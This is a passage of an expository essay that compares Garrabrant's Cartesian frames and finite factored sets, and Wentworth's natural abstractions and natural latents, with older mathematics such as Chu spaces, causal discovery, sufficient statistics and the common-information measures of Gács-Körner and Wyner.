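Meulemans and colleagues have the agent assign probabilities to its own actions, which Levi and Spohn said a deliberating agent should not do. The agent avoids dividing by zero because it gives every action a probability above zero, but this doesn't guarantee sensible expectations about actions it hardly ever takes, as the cosmic ray example shows. Meulemans and colleagues take the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant, and call reflective oracles a "landmark" construction. They also credit Spohn in their introduction, but for a 2003 paper on games in which the players' choices depend on one another. They don't claim to cover everything in *Embedded Agency*, and leave out agents that rewrite their own policies or have them rewritten by the environment.

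## Are Cartesian frames and finite factored sets old mathematics under new names?

*Embedded Agency* describes the difficulties of an agent inside its world mostly in words and pictures. Garrabrant then looked for mathematics that could express them, and proposed Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. In *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk, he says his main strategy is to develop a theory of embedded agents. Both proposals consist of exact definitions and theorems, so a critic can compare them with older mathematics in detail.

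### A table of options and environments

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives a world *a* · *e* in W for each option *a* and environment *e*. One can write it as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present it as a generalization of the tables that decision theorists already use. Here is a frame for the walker with the umbrella:

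| | It rains | It stays fine |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | dry | dry |
| She leaves it at home | soaked | dry |

She can ensure that she stays dry, because every outcome in the top row leaves her dry. She can't ensure that she gets soaked, because neither row leaves her soaked in every outcome. The frame describes only what she can bring about, without probabilities or utilities.

Garrabrant calls a fact controllable if the agent can ensure it and can also prevent it. If the worlds also record what the walker is carrying, she controls whether she has the umbrella. She doesn't control whether she stays dry, because on a fine day she stays dry whatever she does.

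A fact is observable if the agent can make its behaviour depend on it. For any two options, there must be an option that leads to the same world as the first when the fact holds and the same world as the second when it doesn't. Rain isn't observable in the table above, since no row means "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it". If the walker can look out of the window before she decides, the frame represents this by giving her more options. The table then has four rows, one for each policy, and rain becomes observable.

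No fact can be both controllable and observable. If one were, some option would ensure it and another would prevent it. Because the fact is observable, there would also be an option that works like the preventing one if the fact holds and like the ensuring one if it doesn't. Under that option, the fact would hold exactly when it didn't. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the player controls whether the million is there if an infallible predictor fills the box according to her policy. She therefore can't observe it in Garrabrant's sense, even though she can see it.

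### Chu spaces

Researchers can compare two frames over the same worlds by means of a "morphism". A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from A to B and *h* from F to E, such that

*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

for every option *a* in A and every environment *f* in F. It translates options forwards and environments backwards.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild give the example of a driver with two routes. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from her old frame to her new one, which matches each old road and each kind of weather with itself. She can still ensure whatever she could before, because if the morphism matches an old option *a* with *g*(*a*), every world in the row for *g*(*a*) is also in the row for *a*.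 There is no morphism in the other direction, since the old frame has no row of sixes.

Mathematicians already had these definitions. A Chu space over W is a pair of sets with a function from pairs of their elements to W, and its morphisms satisfy the same equation. The general construction comes from Michael Barr's 1979 book on category theory, which has an appendix by his student Po-Hsiang Chu. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher studied the version with plain sets in 1991, calling its objects "games". By the end of that decade, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt was teaching a course on the subject. His *Chu Spaces* (1999) represents ordered sets, topological spaces and vector spaces as Chu spaces, and uses Chu spaces to interpret the operations of linear logic, a logic in which using a premise can use it up.

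Garrabrant openly states in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that "Mathematically, Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces", and that he renamed them "because of my specific interpretation about agency, which also highlights different mathematical questions". The 2021 paper tells philosophers that Cartesian frames are Chu spaces and refers them to Pratt's website. It also keeps the mathematicians' word "biextensional" for a table with no duplicate rows or columns.

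Garrabrant mostly added a way of reading the tables, and some of that has precedents too. In 1982 the game theorists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg described the power of a group of voters by the sets of outcomes it could guarantee, which is very close to listing what an agent can ensure. The treatment of subagents departs further from the older work. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild describe a sales department as a subagent of its corporation, with the rest of the corporation as part of the department's environment. Someone who makes a commitment becomes a subagent of her earlier self, because she keeps only some of her former options. The three also show how an agent's options change when the worlds are described in less detail, for example by ignoring the colour of someone's socks.

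Cartesian frames are old mathematics under a new name, as Garrabrant said himself, but it isn't clear whether he began with Chu spaces or recognized them later. His slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) list three "conceptual parents": Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges signals with its environment, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory, which suggests that he started from agency. If so, he found the precedent before he published and could use its theorems.

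### Working out what came first

Finite factored sets are harder to judge, because they belong to a field with much more existing work. Since the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have represented causes and effects with graphs whose arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. They use a rule called d-separation to work out from the graph which variables are independent. For example, rain and a sprinkler may both wet the grass. If nothing else connects them, they are independent. But someone who sees wet grass and learns that it hasn't rained will suspect the sprinkler, so rain and the sprinkler are dependent once the state of the grass is known.

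Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines used this reasoning in reverse in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Their methods test which variables are independent in the data, then keep the graphs that fit. They require "faithfulness", the assumption that independences in the data come from the causal structure and aren't coincidences. Given data on rain, sprinkler and grass, the methods can show that the arrows point towards the grass. They can't identify the cause when there are only two variables that depend on each other, because an arrow in either direction fits.

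Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, calls Pearl's theory a deep advance but points out that it starts from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may go wrong before any inference begins. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible situations and their probabilities, and to consider every variable that can be defined on them.

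He treats a variable as a partition, a way of sorting the situations into groups. If the situations are 00, 01, 10 and 11, X could be the first bit, Y the second, and V whether the two differ. A factorization is a set of variables such that each combination of their values picks out exactly one situation. Any two of X, Y and V form a factorization. There is also a trivial one, with a single variable that has four values. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations, and the variables in that factorization are its factors.

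Garrabrant defines three further notions:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are X and V, the history of X is just X, but the history of Y is X and V together, since one must know the first bit and whether the second differs from it.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable is before another if its history is part of the other's history, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains something more.

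So X is strictly before Y in this factored set. If the factors were X and Y, neither would be before the other.

His main theorem connects these notions with statistics. Two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The condition covers every such distribution because variables can be independent in one by coincidence. Suppose the factors are X and V, and X comes from a fair coin. Then V and Y are independent, but only until the coin is slightly biased, whereas X and V stay independent whatever the biases are.

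The theorem also covers independence given a third variable. This case is more complicated because learning something can make independent factors dependent. For instance, two coin flips are independent, but someone who learns that the coins landed the same way up can infer either result from the other. Given that information, the history of one coin has to include both flips.

The number of factorizations grows quickly, from 4 for a set of four situations to 61 for six and more than 13 million for twelve. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these numbers, and he added one in April 2021. The missing entry is modest evidence that mathematicians had paid little attention to factorizations of a bare set.

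### Two bits

The method can put two variables in order when tests of independence between them can't. Suppose X and Y have these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| X = 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

X is 0 with probability 0.80, and the bits agree with probability 0.90. The product, 0.72, is the probability that X is 0 and the bits agree. The other combinations also match, so X is independent of V. Y is 0 with probability 0.74, and 0.74 × 0.90 is 0.666, but the probability that Y is 0 and the bits agree is 0.72, so Y is not independent of V.

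Now assume that the independence of X and V is no coincidence, so that they are orthogonal. Garrabrant's argument then goes as follows:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V have no factor in common, so the whole history of X lies in the history of Y.
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning the whole history of V lies in the history of Y.
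4. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, which is in the history of Y but not in the history of X. X is therefore strictly before Y.

The conclusion holds in every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors. Garrabrant extends the argument to a third bit Z that depends on X only through Y, and shows that X comes before Y and Y before Z.

The probabilities in the table could arise from sending the bit X down a noisy line that flips one bit in ten, with Y as the bit that arrives. They could also arise from sending Y down a different line, which flips 2.7 percent of the zeros and 30.8 percent of the ones to produce X. But in the second case, X is independent of V only if the two error rates balance exactly.

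Garrabrant also relates this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1, and either blue or green. Instead of colour, one could use "bleen", which means a blue 0 or a green 1. Logic alone doesn't make colour more basic than bleen, but if colour and number are independent, Garrabrant's method counts them as primitive and bleen as derived. In the example with two bits, "differs from X" is more primitive than Y, although it takes more words to describe.

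Someone using Pearl's graphs could also have put the two bits in order by adding V as a third variable. X and V are independent, but each is statistically dependent on Y, and they become dependent on each other once Y is known. The rain and the sprinkler follow the same pattern, so the usual methods would draw arrows from X and V to Y. Garrabrant's method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to think of V.

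Adding every definable variable to a graph would not help. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows why graphs fail when some variables determine others. One example involves the energies of all the particles in a gas, its temperature, and the reading of an imperfect thermometer. Once the temperature is known, the energies add no information about the reading, and once the energies are known, the temperature adds none either, because one can calculate it from them. No graph can represent all these facts correctly, because the rules of d-separation would then imply that the energies and the temperature together give no information about the reading, which is false.

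### Additive noise

Researchers on causal discovery had found other ways to tell cause from effect with only two variables. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, looked for an equation of the form

Y = *f*(X) + N

in which the noise N is independent of X. If the data fit such an equation in one direction but not the other, they take the direction that fits to be the causal one. They justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. When a variable has only a few values, they allow the sum to wrap round like the hours on a clock. For bits this means that 1 + 1 = 0.

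With the probabilities in the table, Y = X + V, and V is independent of X. For the reverse direction to work, X would have to equal a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. None of the four functions of a single bit satisfies this. If the function is constant, the noise is X or its opposite, and otherwise it is V or its opposite. All of these depend on Y, so X counts as the cause under this method.

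For two bits, this is the same calculation as Garrabrant's, since both methods test whether V is independent of X but not of Y. They also fail in the same case. If X comes from a fair coin, V is independent of both bits, and Peters and colleagues' method returns an inconclusive result. No factored set can explain both independences, so someone using Garrabrant's method would have to treat one of them as a coincidence without knowing which.

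Other researchers had taken the two-valued case further. *Discovering causal structures in binary exclusive-or skew acyclic models* (2012) deals with any number of bits, each of which is a function of earlier bits that chance then flips. Its algorithm recovers the order, starting from the last bit, if the number of observations is well above 2 to the power of the number of bits. The follow-up, *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (2014), explains that the chance of a flip must not be 0 or one half. In the table it is 0.1. Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, worked out which equations the probabilities of two bits satisfy under different causal structures. For a first bit that noise may flip to give the second, the equation is

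P(00) × P(10) = P(01) × P(11)

and here both sides equal 0.0144.

The simplest demonstration of what finite factored sets can do was therefore at least nine years old, and an algorithm for the general two-valued case already existed. But Peters and colleagues assume additive noise, while Garrabrant assumes only that independences have a structural explanation. His argument works for any V that is independent of X, as long as any two of X, Y and V determine the third. Additive noise meets this condition whenever *f* gives a different result for each value of X, but so do many relations that involve no addition.

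The older work was further along in practice. Peters and colleagues had an efficient algorithm and tested it on synthetic and real data. Garrabrant didn't know whether any algorithm could always decide which orderings follow from a given list of independences, and he offered no algorithm for inferring orderings from data.

### Axioms for independence

The statistician Philip Dawid approached independence more abstractly. In 2001 he defined a "separoid" as a collection of objects with a relation "*x* is irrelevant to *y* given *z*" that obeys a short list of axioms. One is that if *x* is irrelevant to *y*, then *y* is irrelevant to *x*. The objects are also ordered. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015), which Dawid co-wrote, places one variable below another if the first is a function of the second. Variables that determine one another, which cause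 trouble for graphs, therefore fit naturally into Dawid's theory.

Garrabrant's orthogonality obeys Dawid's axioms. Orthogonality amounts to independence in every distribution that fits the factors, and independence in any single distribution obeys the axioms. Dawid's axioms are therefore a precedent for the theory's general rules, but they don't include factors or histories, and they give no way to tell which variable came first.

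Partitions had also been used this way before. *Algebras of Information. An Axiomatic Foundation* (2017) traces one notion of independence between partitions to a 1995 book by Jürg Kohlas and Paul-André Monney. Each partition stands for a question, and two questions are independent if an answer to one never rules out an answer to the other. By this definition, any two of X, Y and V are independent, because all four combinations of their values can occur. Orthogonality is stricter and depends on the choice of factors, so it can hold for X and V but not for the other pairs.

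### Factored space models

Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets by comparing them with Pearl's theory. *Factored space models* gives a fuller account of how they relate to research on causality. Researchers in Amsterdam and Frankfurt wrote the paper with researchers at MIRI. According to its contribution statement, Garrabrant conceived the framework and found the first proof of the main theorem, Matthias Mayer found a more elegant proof, and Magdalena Wache made the connections to existing literature. *Factored space models* replaces the term "orthogonality" with "structural independence" and presents the factors as independent sources of randomness, much like the background variables in Pearl's models.

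They also show how to turn any of Pearl's graphs into a factored space. If X and Y each take two values, an arrow from X to Y gives three factors: the value of X, the value Y would have if X were 0, and the value Y would have if X were 1. Statisticians have long used something similar, called "potential outcomes", to define the effect of a treatment. In this space, V depends on all three factors, so X and V are not structurally independent. X and V are independent in the table only because the chance of an error happens to be 10 percent for both values of X. The space with X and V as its factors requires the two error rates to be equal, and no graph with just X and Y as its nodes can express that requirement.

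The main theorem then includes the classic theorem about d-separation as a special case, and extends it to variables that are functions of others. Garrabrant and colleagues add that to show two variables are structurally independent, it is enough to show that they stay independent when the probabilities of the factors vary a little in any direction, rather than in every suitable distribution. If the noisy line's error rate and the sender's preference for zeros both drifted from day to day, and X and V stayed independent, that would be strong evidence that their independence is structural.

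In their review of related work, they credit Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl with a 1990 extension of d-separation to variables determined by other variables, and show that it still fails in cases like the thermometer. They say that Lee and Spekkens considered the same kind of independence between functions of variables, but only for two bits. They don't cite Dawid, and they don't cite the work on additive noise in discrete data or the papers on flipped bits, although they cite a later textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf. A reader would not learn that an algorithm for ordering many bits already existed.

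None of these omissions undermines the theorem. The additive-noise papers prove that particular kinds of equation reveal the direction of cause and effect, while Garrabrant's theorem identifies exactly which independences a given set of random sources guarantees among any variables computed from them. None of the older works discussed here contains that result. The overlap is in the application, where a comparison would have helped most, because the algorithms for additive noise might have suggested how to make his method usable. Mayer has since extended the idea beyond finite sets in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024).

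### What it means to observe something

Garrabrant also wanted to use factored sets to define when an agent inside the world may take a fact for granted, a use that the literature on causal discovery doesn't share. Let A be the agent's choice, and let W cover everything the agent cares about. He says that A observes an event if A is orthogonal to whether the event happens, and orthogonal to W given that the event doesn't happen. The agent can then assume that the event has happened, because its choice can't affect whether the event happens and makes no difference to W if it doesn't.

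In the theory of Cartesian frames, the player in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes doesn't count as observing whether the million is there, because her choice affects whether it is. In counterfactual mugging, the agent doesn't count as observing tails, because its choice decides its payoff on heads, even though that choice has no effect on the coin.

These conditions restate the difference between counterfactual mugging and the umbrella problem in terms of independence. With Garrabrant's definition, a modeller can check them from the factors alone, before assigning probabilities or utilities, but the definition doesn't determine what an agent should do when the conditions fail.

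## Does the natural abstractions programme restate known statistics?

Garrabrant's method considers every variable anyone could define on a set of situations, but people use very few of them. They have a word for temperature but not for the combined speed of every seventh molecule in a room. John Wentworth thinks many different learners, not only humans, would arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts.

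Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he divides it into three claims. The first is that most physical systems have a small summary of everything about them that matters far away. A gear has a huge number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle. The second is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of learners will use about the same summaries. If all three are true, an AI system will probably have concepts that correspond to the things people care about, such as trees and other people.

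The first two claims are about the physical world, and no theorem can establish them. Wentworth expected the third to require theorems, with experiments to show which theorems were worth proving. The charge of restating known statistics concerns the mathematics, but the empirical part also has precedents. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) compare the empirical part to the philosophical debate about "natural kinds", categories that reflect real divisions in the world. They also note that machine learning researchers had been testing since at least 2014 whether different neural networks learn the same features, with mixed results.

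### What survives a long chain

Wentworth's Telephone theorem takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two bits. Each player passes on the first bit perfectly but flips the second one time in ten. After *n* players, the probability that the second bit is still right is

½ + ½ × 0.8^*n*

which is about 55 percent after 10 players and 51 percent after 20. In the end, only the first bit survives. Wentworth summed up the theorem by writing that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". He thinks chaos has the same effect in physics. If balls bounce around in a box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict anything except conserved quantities such as the total energy.

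Let M₁ be the original message and Mₙ the message at the *n*th player. A listener at that point can summarize what she has learned as P(M₁ | Mₙ), the probabilities she gives to the possible originals. According to the theorem, these probabilities converge as *n* grows. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the first full proof, about a year and a half after Wentworth's sketch. Their proof uses mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. The mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ never increases along the line and can't be negative, so it must approach a limit.

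Lévy's downward theorem, a much older textbook result, gives the same conclusion more directly. It implies that if someone discards more and more of her evidence, her probability for any given event settles down. A listener who hears every player from the *n*th onwards has the same probabilities for the original message as someone who hears only the *n*th, because the later players tell her nothing more about it. Moving down the line is therefore equivalent to discarding evidence, which makes the Telephone theorem a special case of Lévy's.

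The theorem also proves less than Wentworth's summary suggests. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that it doesn't limit how much information survives, since it applies equally to a line of players who pass on everything. Information also doesn't have to be passed on perfectly to survive. Suppose the first player flips the second bit 10 percent of the time, the next 1 percent, the next 0.1 percent, and so on. No player is perfectly reliable, but the bit is still right about 89 percent of the time however long the line is. Wentworth discussed such cases in his original post, but some of his later summaries left them out.

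### The two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later found a definition that doesn't need a chain. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, such as the bias of a coin. If the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is "natural" when it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given Λ.
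- Redundancy: one can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of it. A thermometer in either portion would give the same reading. Once the temperature is known, knowing how the molecules move in one portion is almost no help in predicting how they move in the other.

Now suppose someone flips a coin 100 times, having started out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let X₁ be the first 50 flips and X₂ the other 50. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately. If the bias is near one half, the standard error of an estimate from 50 flips is

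√(½ × ½ / 50) ≈ 0.07

so the two halves usually lead to similar estimates.

How good the approximation is depends on the version of the redundancy condition. In *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell required only that leaving out any one observation should lose little information about the latent. Leaving out one of the 100 flips loses about 0.007 bits, so the bias easily meets this condition. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* introduced a stronger condition, that each part alone should give about as much information as all the parts together. If the flips are split into two halves, each half gives about 2.3 bits of information about the bias, roughly half a bit less than the 2.7 bits from all 100. More flips would not remove this difference, because doubling a large number of flips adds about half a bit, though the difference would become a smaller share of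 the total.

### Sufficient statistics

The oldest precedent is R. A. Fisher's idea of a sufficient statistic, which dates from the early 1920s. It is a summary of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about some unknown quantity θ. In symbols, a summary T of the data X is sufficient if

P(X | T, θ) = P(X | T)

For the 100 flips, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. Given 63 heads, every order is equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so knowing the order doesn't help estimate the bias. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, as is true of the number of heads. The pair of head counts for the two halves is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal, because one can't compute the pair from the total.

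Similarly, one can compute a natural latent from any other variable that makes the two parts independent. When both conditions hold exactly, the natural latent is the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for predicting X₂, and also that of X₂ for predicting X₁.

In the coin example, though, the total number of heads is not a natural latent. If the total is 63 and the first half had 30 heads, the second half must have had 33. The halves are therefore not independent given the total, and neither half reveals the total by itself. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about die rolls, and warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from overlooking it. The quantity that statisticians estimate here is approximately a natural latent, but the total, their standard summary of the data, is not.

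Wentworth also drew openly on a theorem about sufficient statistics that Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois proved independently in the 1930s. Suppose a summary of fixed length is sufficient for any number of independent observations. The theorem shows that, under certain technical conditions, the observations must come from an "exponential family", a class of distributions with a simple common form. Coin flips have this form. The probability of a particular sequence of *n* flips with *k* heads is

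θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*) = exp[*k* log(θ/(1 − θ)) + *n* log(1 − θ)]

and the flips affect it only through *k*.

Wentworth extended the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem to networks of variables in which each depends directly on only a few others, and kept the theorem's name in the title of his version. Chan, Lang and Jenner supplied a formal proof, apart from some technical conditions. Wentworth had hoped to show that natural abstractions lead to distributions of the simple form the theorem describes. He later told them that his proof of the missing step was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the claim was false. This part of the programme therefore generalized a known theorem, with credit, rather than reinventing it, but the generalization may not be useful for its original purpose.

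### Common information

The closest precedents come from information theory. In the 1970s, researchers gave two different accounts of what a pair of variables has in common.

dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page of documentation for a software package, presents the first answer as a game. Each player sees one of the variables and can't communicate with the other. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked for the most informative variable that both players could work out with certainty. If V stands for such a variable and H(V) for its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record it, their measure is

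the largest H(V) such that X₁ alone determines V and X₂ alone determines V

Aaron Wyner proposed the second answer in 1975. He looked for a variable W that explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂ while containing as little information about them as possible. With I for mutual information, his measure is

the smallest I(X₁, X₂; W) such that X₁ and X₂ are independent given W

Gács and Körner's requirement is redundancy, and Wyner's is mediation.

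The two measures give very different values for the two halves of the coin flips. Any sequence in the first half can occur with any sequence in the second, so the two players can be certain of agreeing only if they ignore what they see. Gács and Körner's measure is therefore zero. Given the bias, the halves are independent, and the bias contains about 2.7 bits of information about them, so Wyner's measure is at most about 2.7 bits. The mutual information between the halves is about 1.8 bits. Gács and Körner's measure never exceeds the mutual information and Wyner's is never less than it, so Wyner's measure is between about 1.8 and 2.7 bits.

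All three quantities are equal if, for example, two envelopes each hold a copy of the same number along with an unrelated number of their own. The shared number is then a natural latent. In general, the three are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists, and information theorists have known the conditions for this since the 1970s. Exact natural latents were therefore already known under another name. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a LessWrong post, points out this connection and argues that the theory of natural latents is about the difference between the two measures.

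Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is also very close to this older work. It states that any variable W that satisfies mediation determines any variable V that satisfies redundancy. With two parts, the exact version has a short proof:

1. Fix the value of W. X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. So the value of V worked out from X₁ is independent of the value worked out from X₂.
3. But these are always the same value, and a variable that is independent of itself can't vary.
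4. So once W is fixed, V is fixed too.

Gács and Körner's measure therefore can't be larger than Wyner's. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem again in terms of information theory.

Wentworth and Lorell added bounds on the error when the conditions hold only approximately. Gács and Körner's measure needs such bounds because a little noise can reduce it to zero. For two parts, if mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then knowing W leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about V. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Knowing the coin's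 bias must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) also relaxes the older definition. It proposes a measure that includes Gács and Körner's as a special case and can be estimated from data. Wentworth had wanted practical algorithms for finding abstractions since 2021, so he could have used this work.

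### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced a way to trade the size of a summary against its usefulness. Given data X and a target Y, the "information bottleneck" method looks for the summary T that minimizes

I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

where β is the value placed on each bit of information about the target. Let X be the first half of the coin flips and Y the second. The number of heads in the first half takes about 5.7 bits to record and keeps all 1.8 bits of information about the second half. Recording only whether more than 25 flips came up heads takes about 1 bit and keeps about 0.7. Of these two summaries, the shorter is better if β is below about 4.5. As β grows, the best summary approaches the minimal sufficient statistic.

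Chan, Lang and Jenner thought one variant of the bottleneck, which minimizes the entropy of the summary, was quite similar in motivation to Wentworth's work. But the bottleneck requires a choice of target and gives a range of answers as β changes, whereas a natural latent treats the parts alike and involves no trade-off. A natural latent also may not exist. For instance, two single flips of a coin have no good natural latent, because they are too little data to identify the bias. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* brings the two ideas closer by suggesting a search for latents that share a lot of information with every part but have low entropy. This is probably easier to compute than the two original conditions.

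### Causal abstraction

Another group of researchers asked when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed that changing something in the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as summarizing first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model.

Suppose 100 coins lie on a table and a machine pays a dollar for each one showing heads. Anyone who turns coins over until 63 show heads gets 63 dollars, whichever coins they turn, so the number of heads is a good causal summary. If the machine paid an extra ten dollars when the last coin showed heads, different ways of getting to 63 heads could produce different payouts, and the number of heads would no longer be a good causal summary.

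Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened this definition in 2019 because a convenient choice of probabilities could hide differences between the two models. Since 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied the approach to neural networks. They replace part of a network's internal state with the state a different input would have produced and check whether the output changes as a simple causal model predicts.

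These conditions differ from the ones for natural latents, which involve probabilities but not interventions. Turning over coins that have already landed changes the number of heads, but not the bias that made them land as they did. Both lines of research aim to find trustworthy high-level descriptions, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists causal abstraction as a related field. Wentworth could have learned from causal abstraction how to test whether a network uses a concept, but his theorems don't repeat its results.

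### The 2023 review and Wentworth's reply

One of Chan, Lang and Jenner's complaints in their review was that Wentworth showed "little engagement with existing work". They wrote that many people had already thought about similar concepts, and that discussing their work would have given him ideas and evidence to use and helped readers see which parts of his own work were new. They didn't accuse him of repeating anyone's theorem.

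One close match is between Gibbs sampling and one of Wentworth's early definitions of redundancy, as he had pointed out himself. His definition involves picking a variable at random, drawing a new value for it given all the others, and repeating this many times. Any information about the original values that survives is redundant. Gibbs sampling is essentially the same procedure, but statisticians usually want the influence of the starting values to fade quickly, while Wentworth was interested in the information that persists.

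Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote much more about gaps in the theory. The definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of each reveals which side the other is on. That redundancy can disappear if the variables are instead the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, although physicists use both descriptions. The theory also doesn't account for how hard it is to extract information. An encrypted message may contain all the information in the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it can't use that information.

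They also wanted more rigour. Wentworth had written of one set of results that he would mostly ignore the mathematical subtleties and hope a mathematician would clean them up later, but no one had done so. His proof sketch for the first theorem in that set was wrong. He had also described the claim that distant information has a small summary as "basically proven", though none of the theorems addressed the summary's size.

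Wentworth agreed with the reviewers that the theory needed to deal with how learners represent information and with finite distances, and said he had been overexcited about what he had proved. On the choice of variables, he replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. One reviewer doubted this, since a description that uses the centre of mass of many particles seems perfectly reasonable. Wentworth defended his informal style by arguing that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right formal setting, and said that academia rewards work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. His point-by-point reply didn't address the complaint about existing work.

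His defence of informality doesn't cover that complaint either. Someone still looking for the right definition has good reason to check what other people have tried. The definition he and Lorell eventually settled on combines two conditions that information theorists had studied for decades.

### Translating between two models

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents the theory with full proofs. It begins with W. V. Quine's problem that two theories can make identical predictions while describing the world in completely different terms. In the paper's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

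They prove that Alice has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. A natural latent satisfies redundancy, so by their central theorem Bob's latent determines it. For the converse, they note that Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he picks, so each part alone has to determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

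Suppose Alice explains two portions of a gas by their temperature, and Bob explains them by tracking every molecule in between. Bob may have no word for temperature, but he can calculate it from his model. Similarly, a scientist whose concepts are natural latents can expect them to be calculable from any later theory that makes the same predictions and accounts for everything the two parts of the system have in common.

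The paper answers the criticism about missing proofs. Its results also apply to finite systems and to cases where the two conditions hold only approximately, which deals with much of the complaint about infinite limits. It doesn't settle how to choose the variables, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up their observations. It also doesn't show that the translation is practical to compute. A reviewer on LessWrong had also asked for more contact with learning theory, to find out which abstractions a learner can acquire from a reasonable amount of data. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents.

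The criticism about existing work still applies. The paper's five references are to Quine, Pearl's textbook on causality and three works on neural networks. It doesn't mention sufficient statistics, the information bottleneck, Gács and Körner or Wyner. The question about translation seems to be Wentworth and Lorell's own, and it appears in none of the precedents described here. But an information theorist reading the paper would have to work out alone that its two conditions were familiar.

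### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, who also worked with Garrabrant and Lang on factored space models, proposed another theory of concepts in 2025, called condensation. In a review also called *Condensation*, Demski (2025) thinks its goals and methods resemble those of natural latents. He introduces it by contrast with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded. Compression mixes information together, he writes in *Condensation and relevance*, whereas condensation stores it in separate pieces, so that someone with a typical question needs to look up only a few of them.

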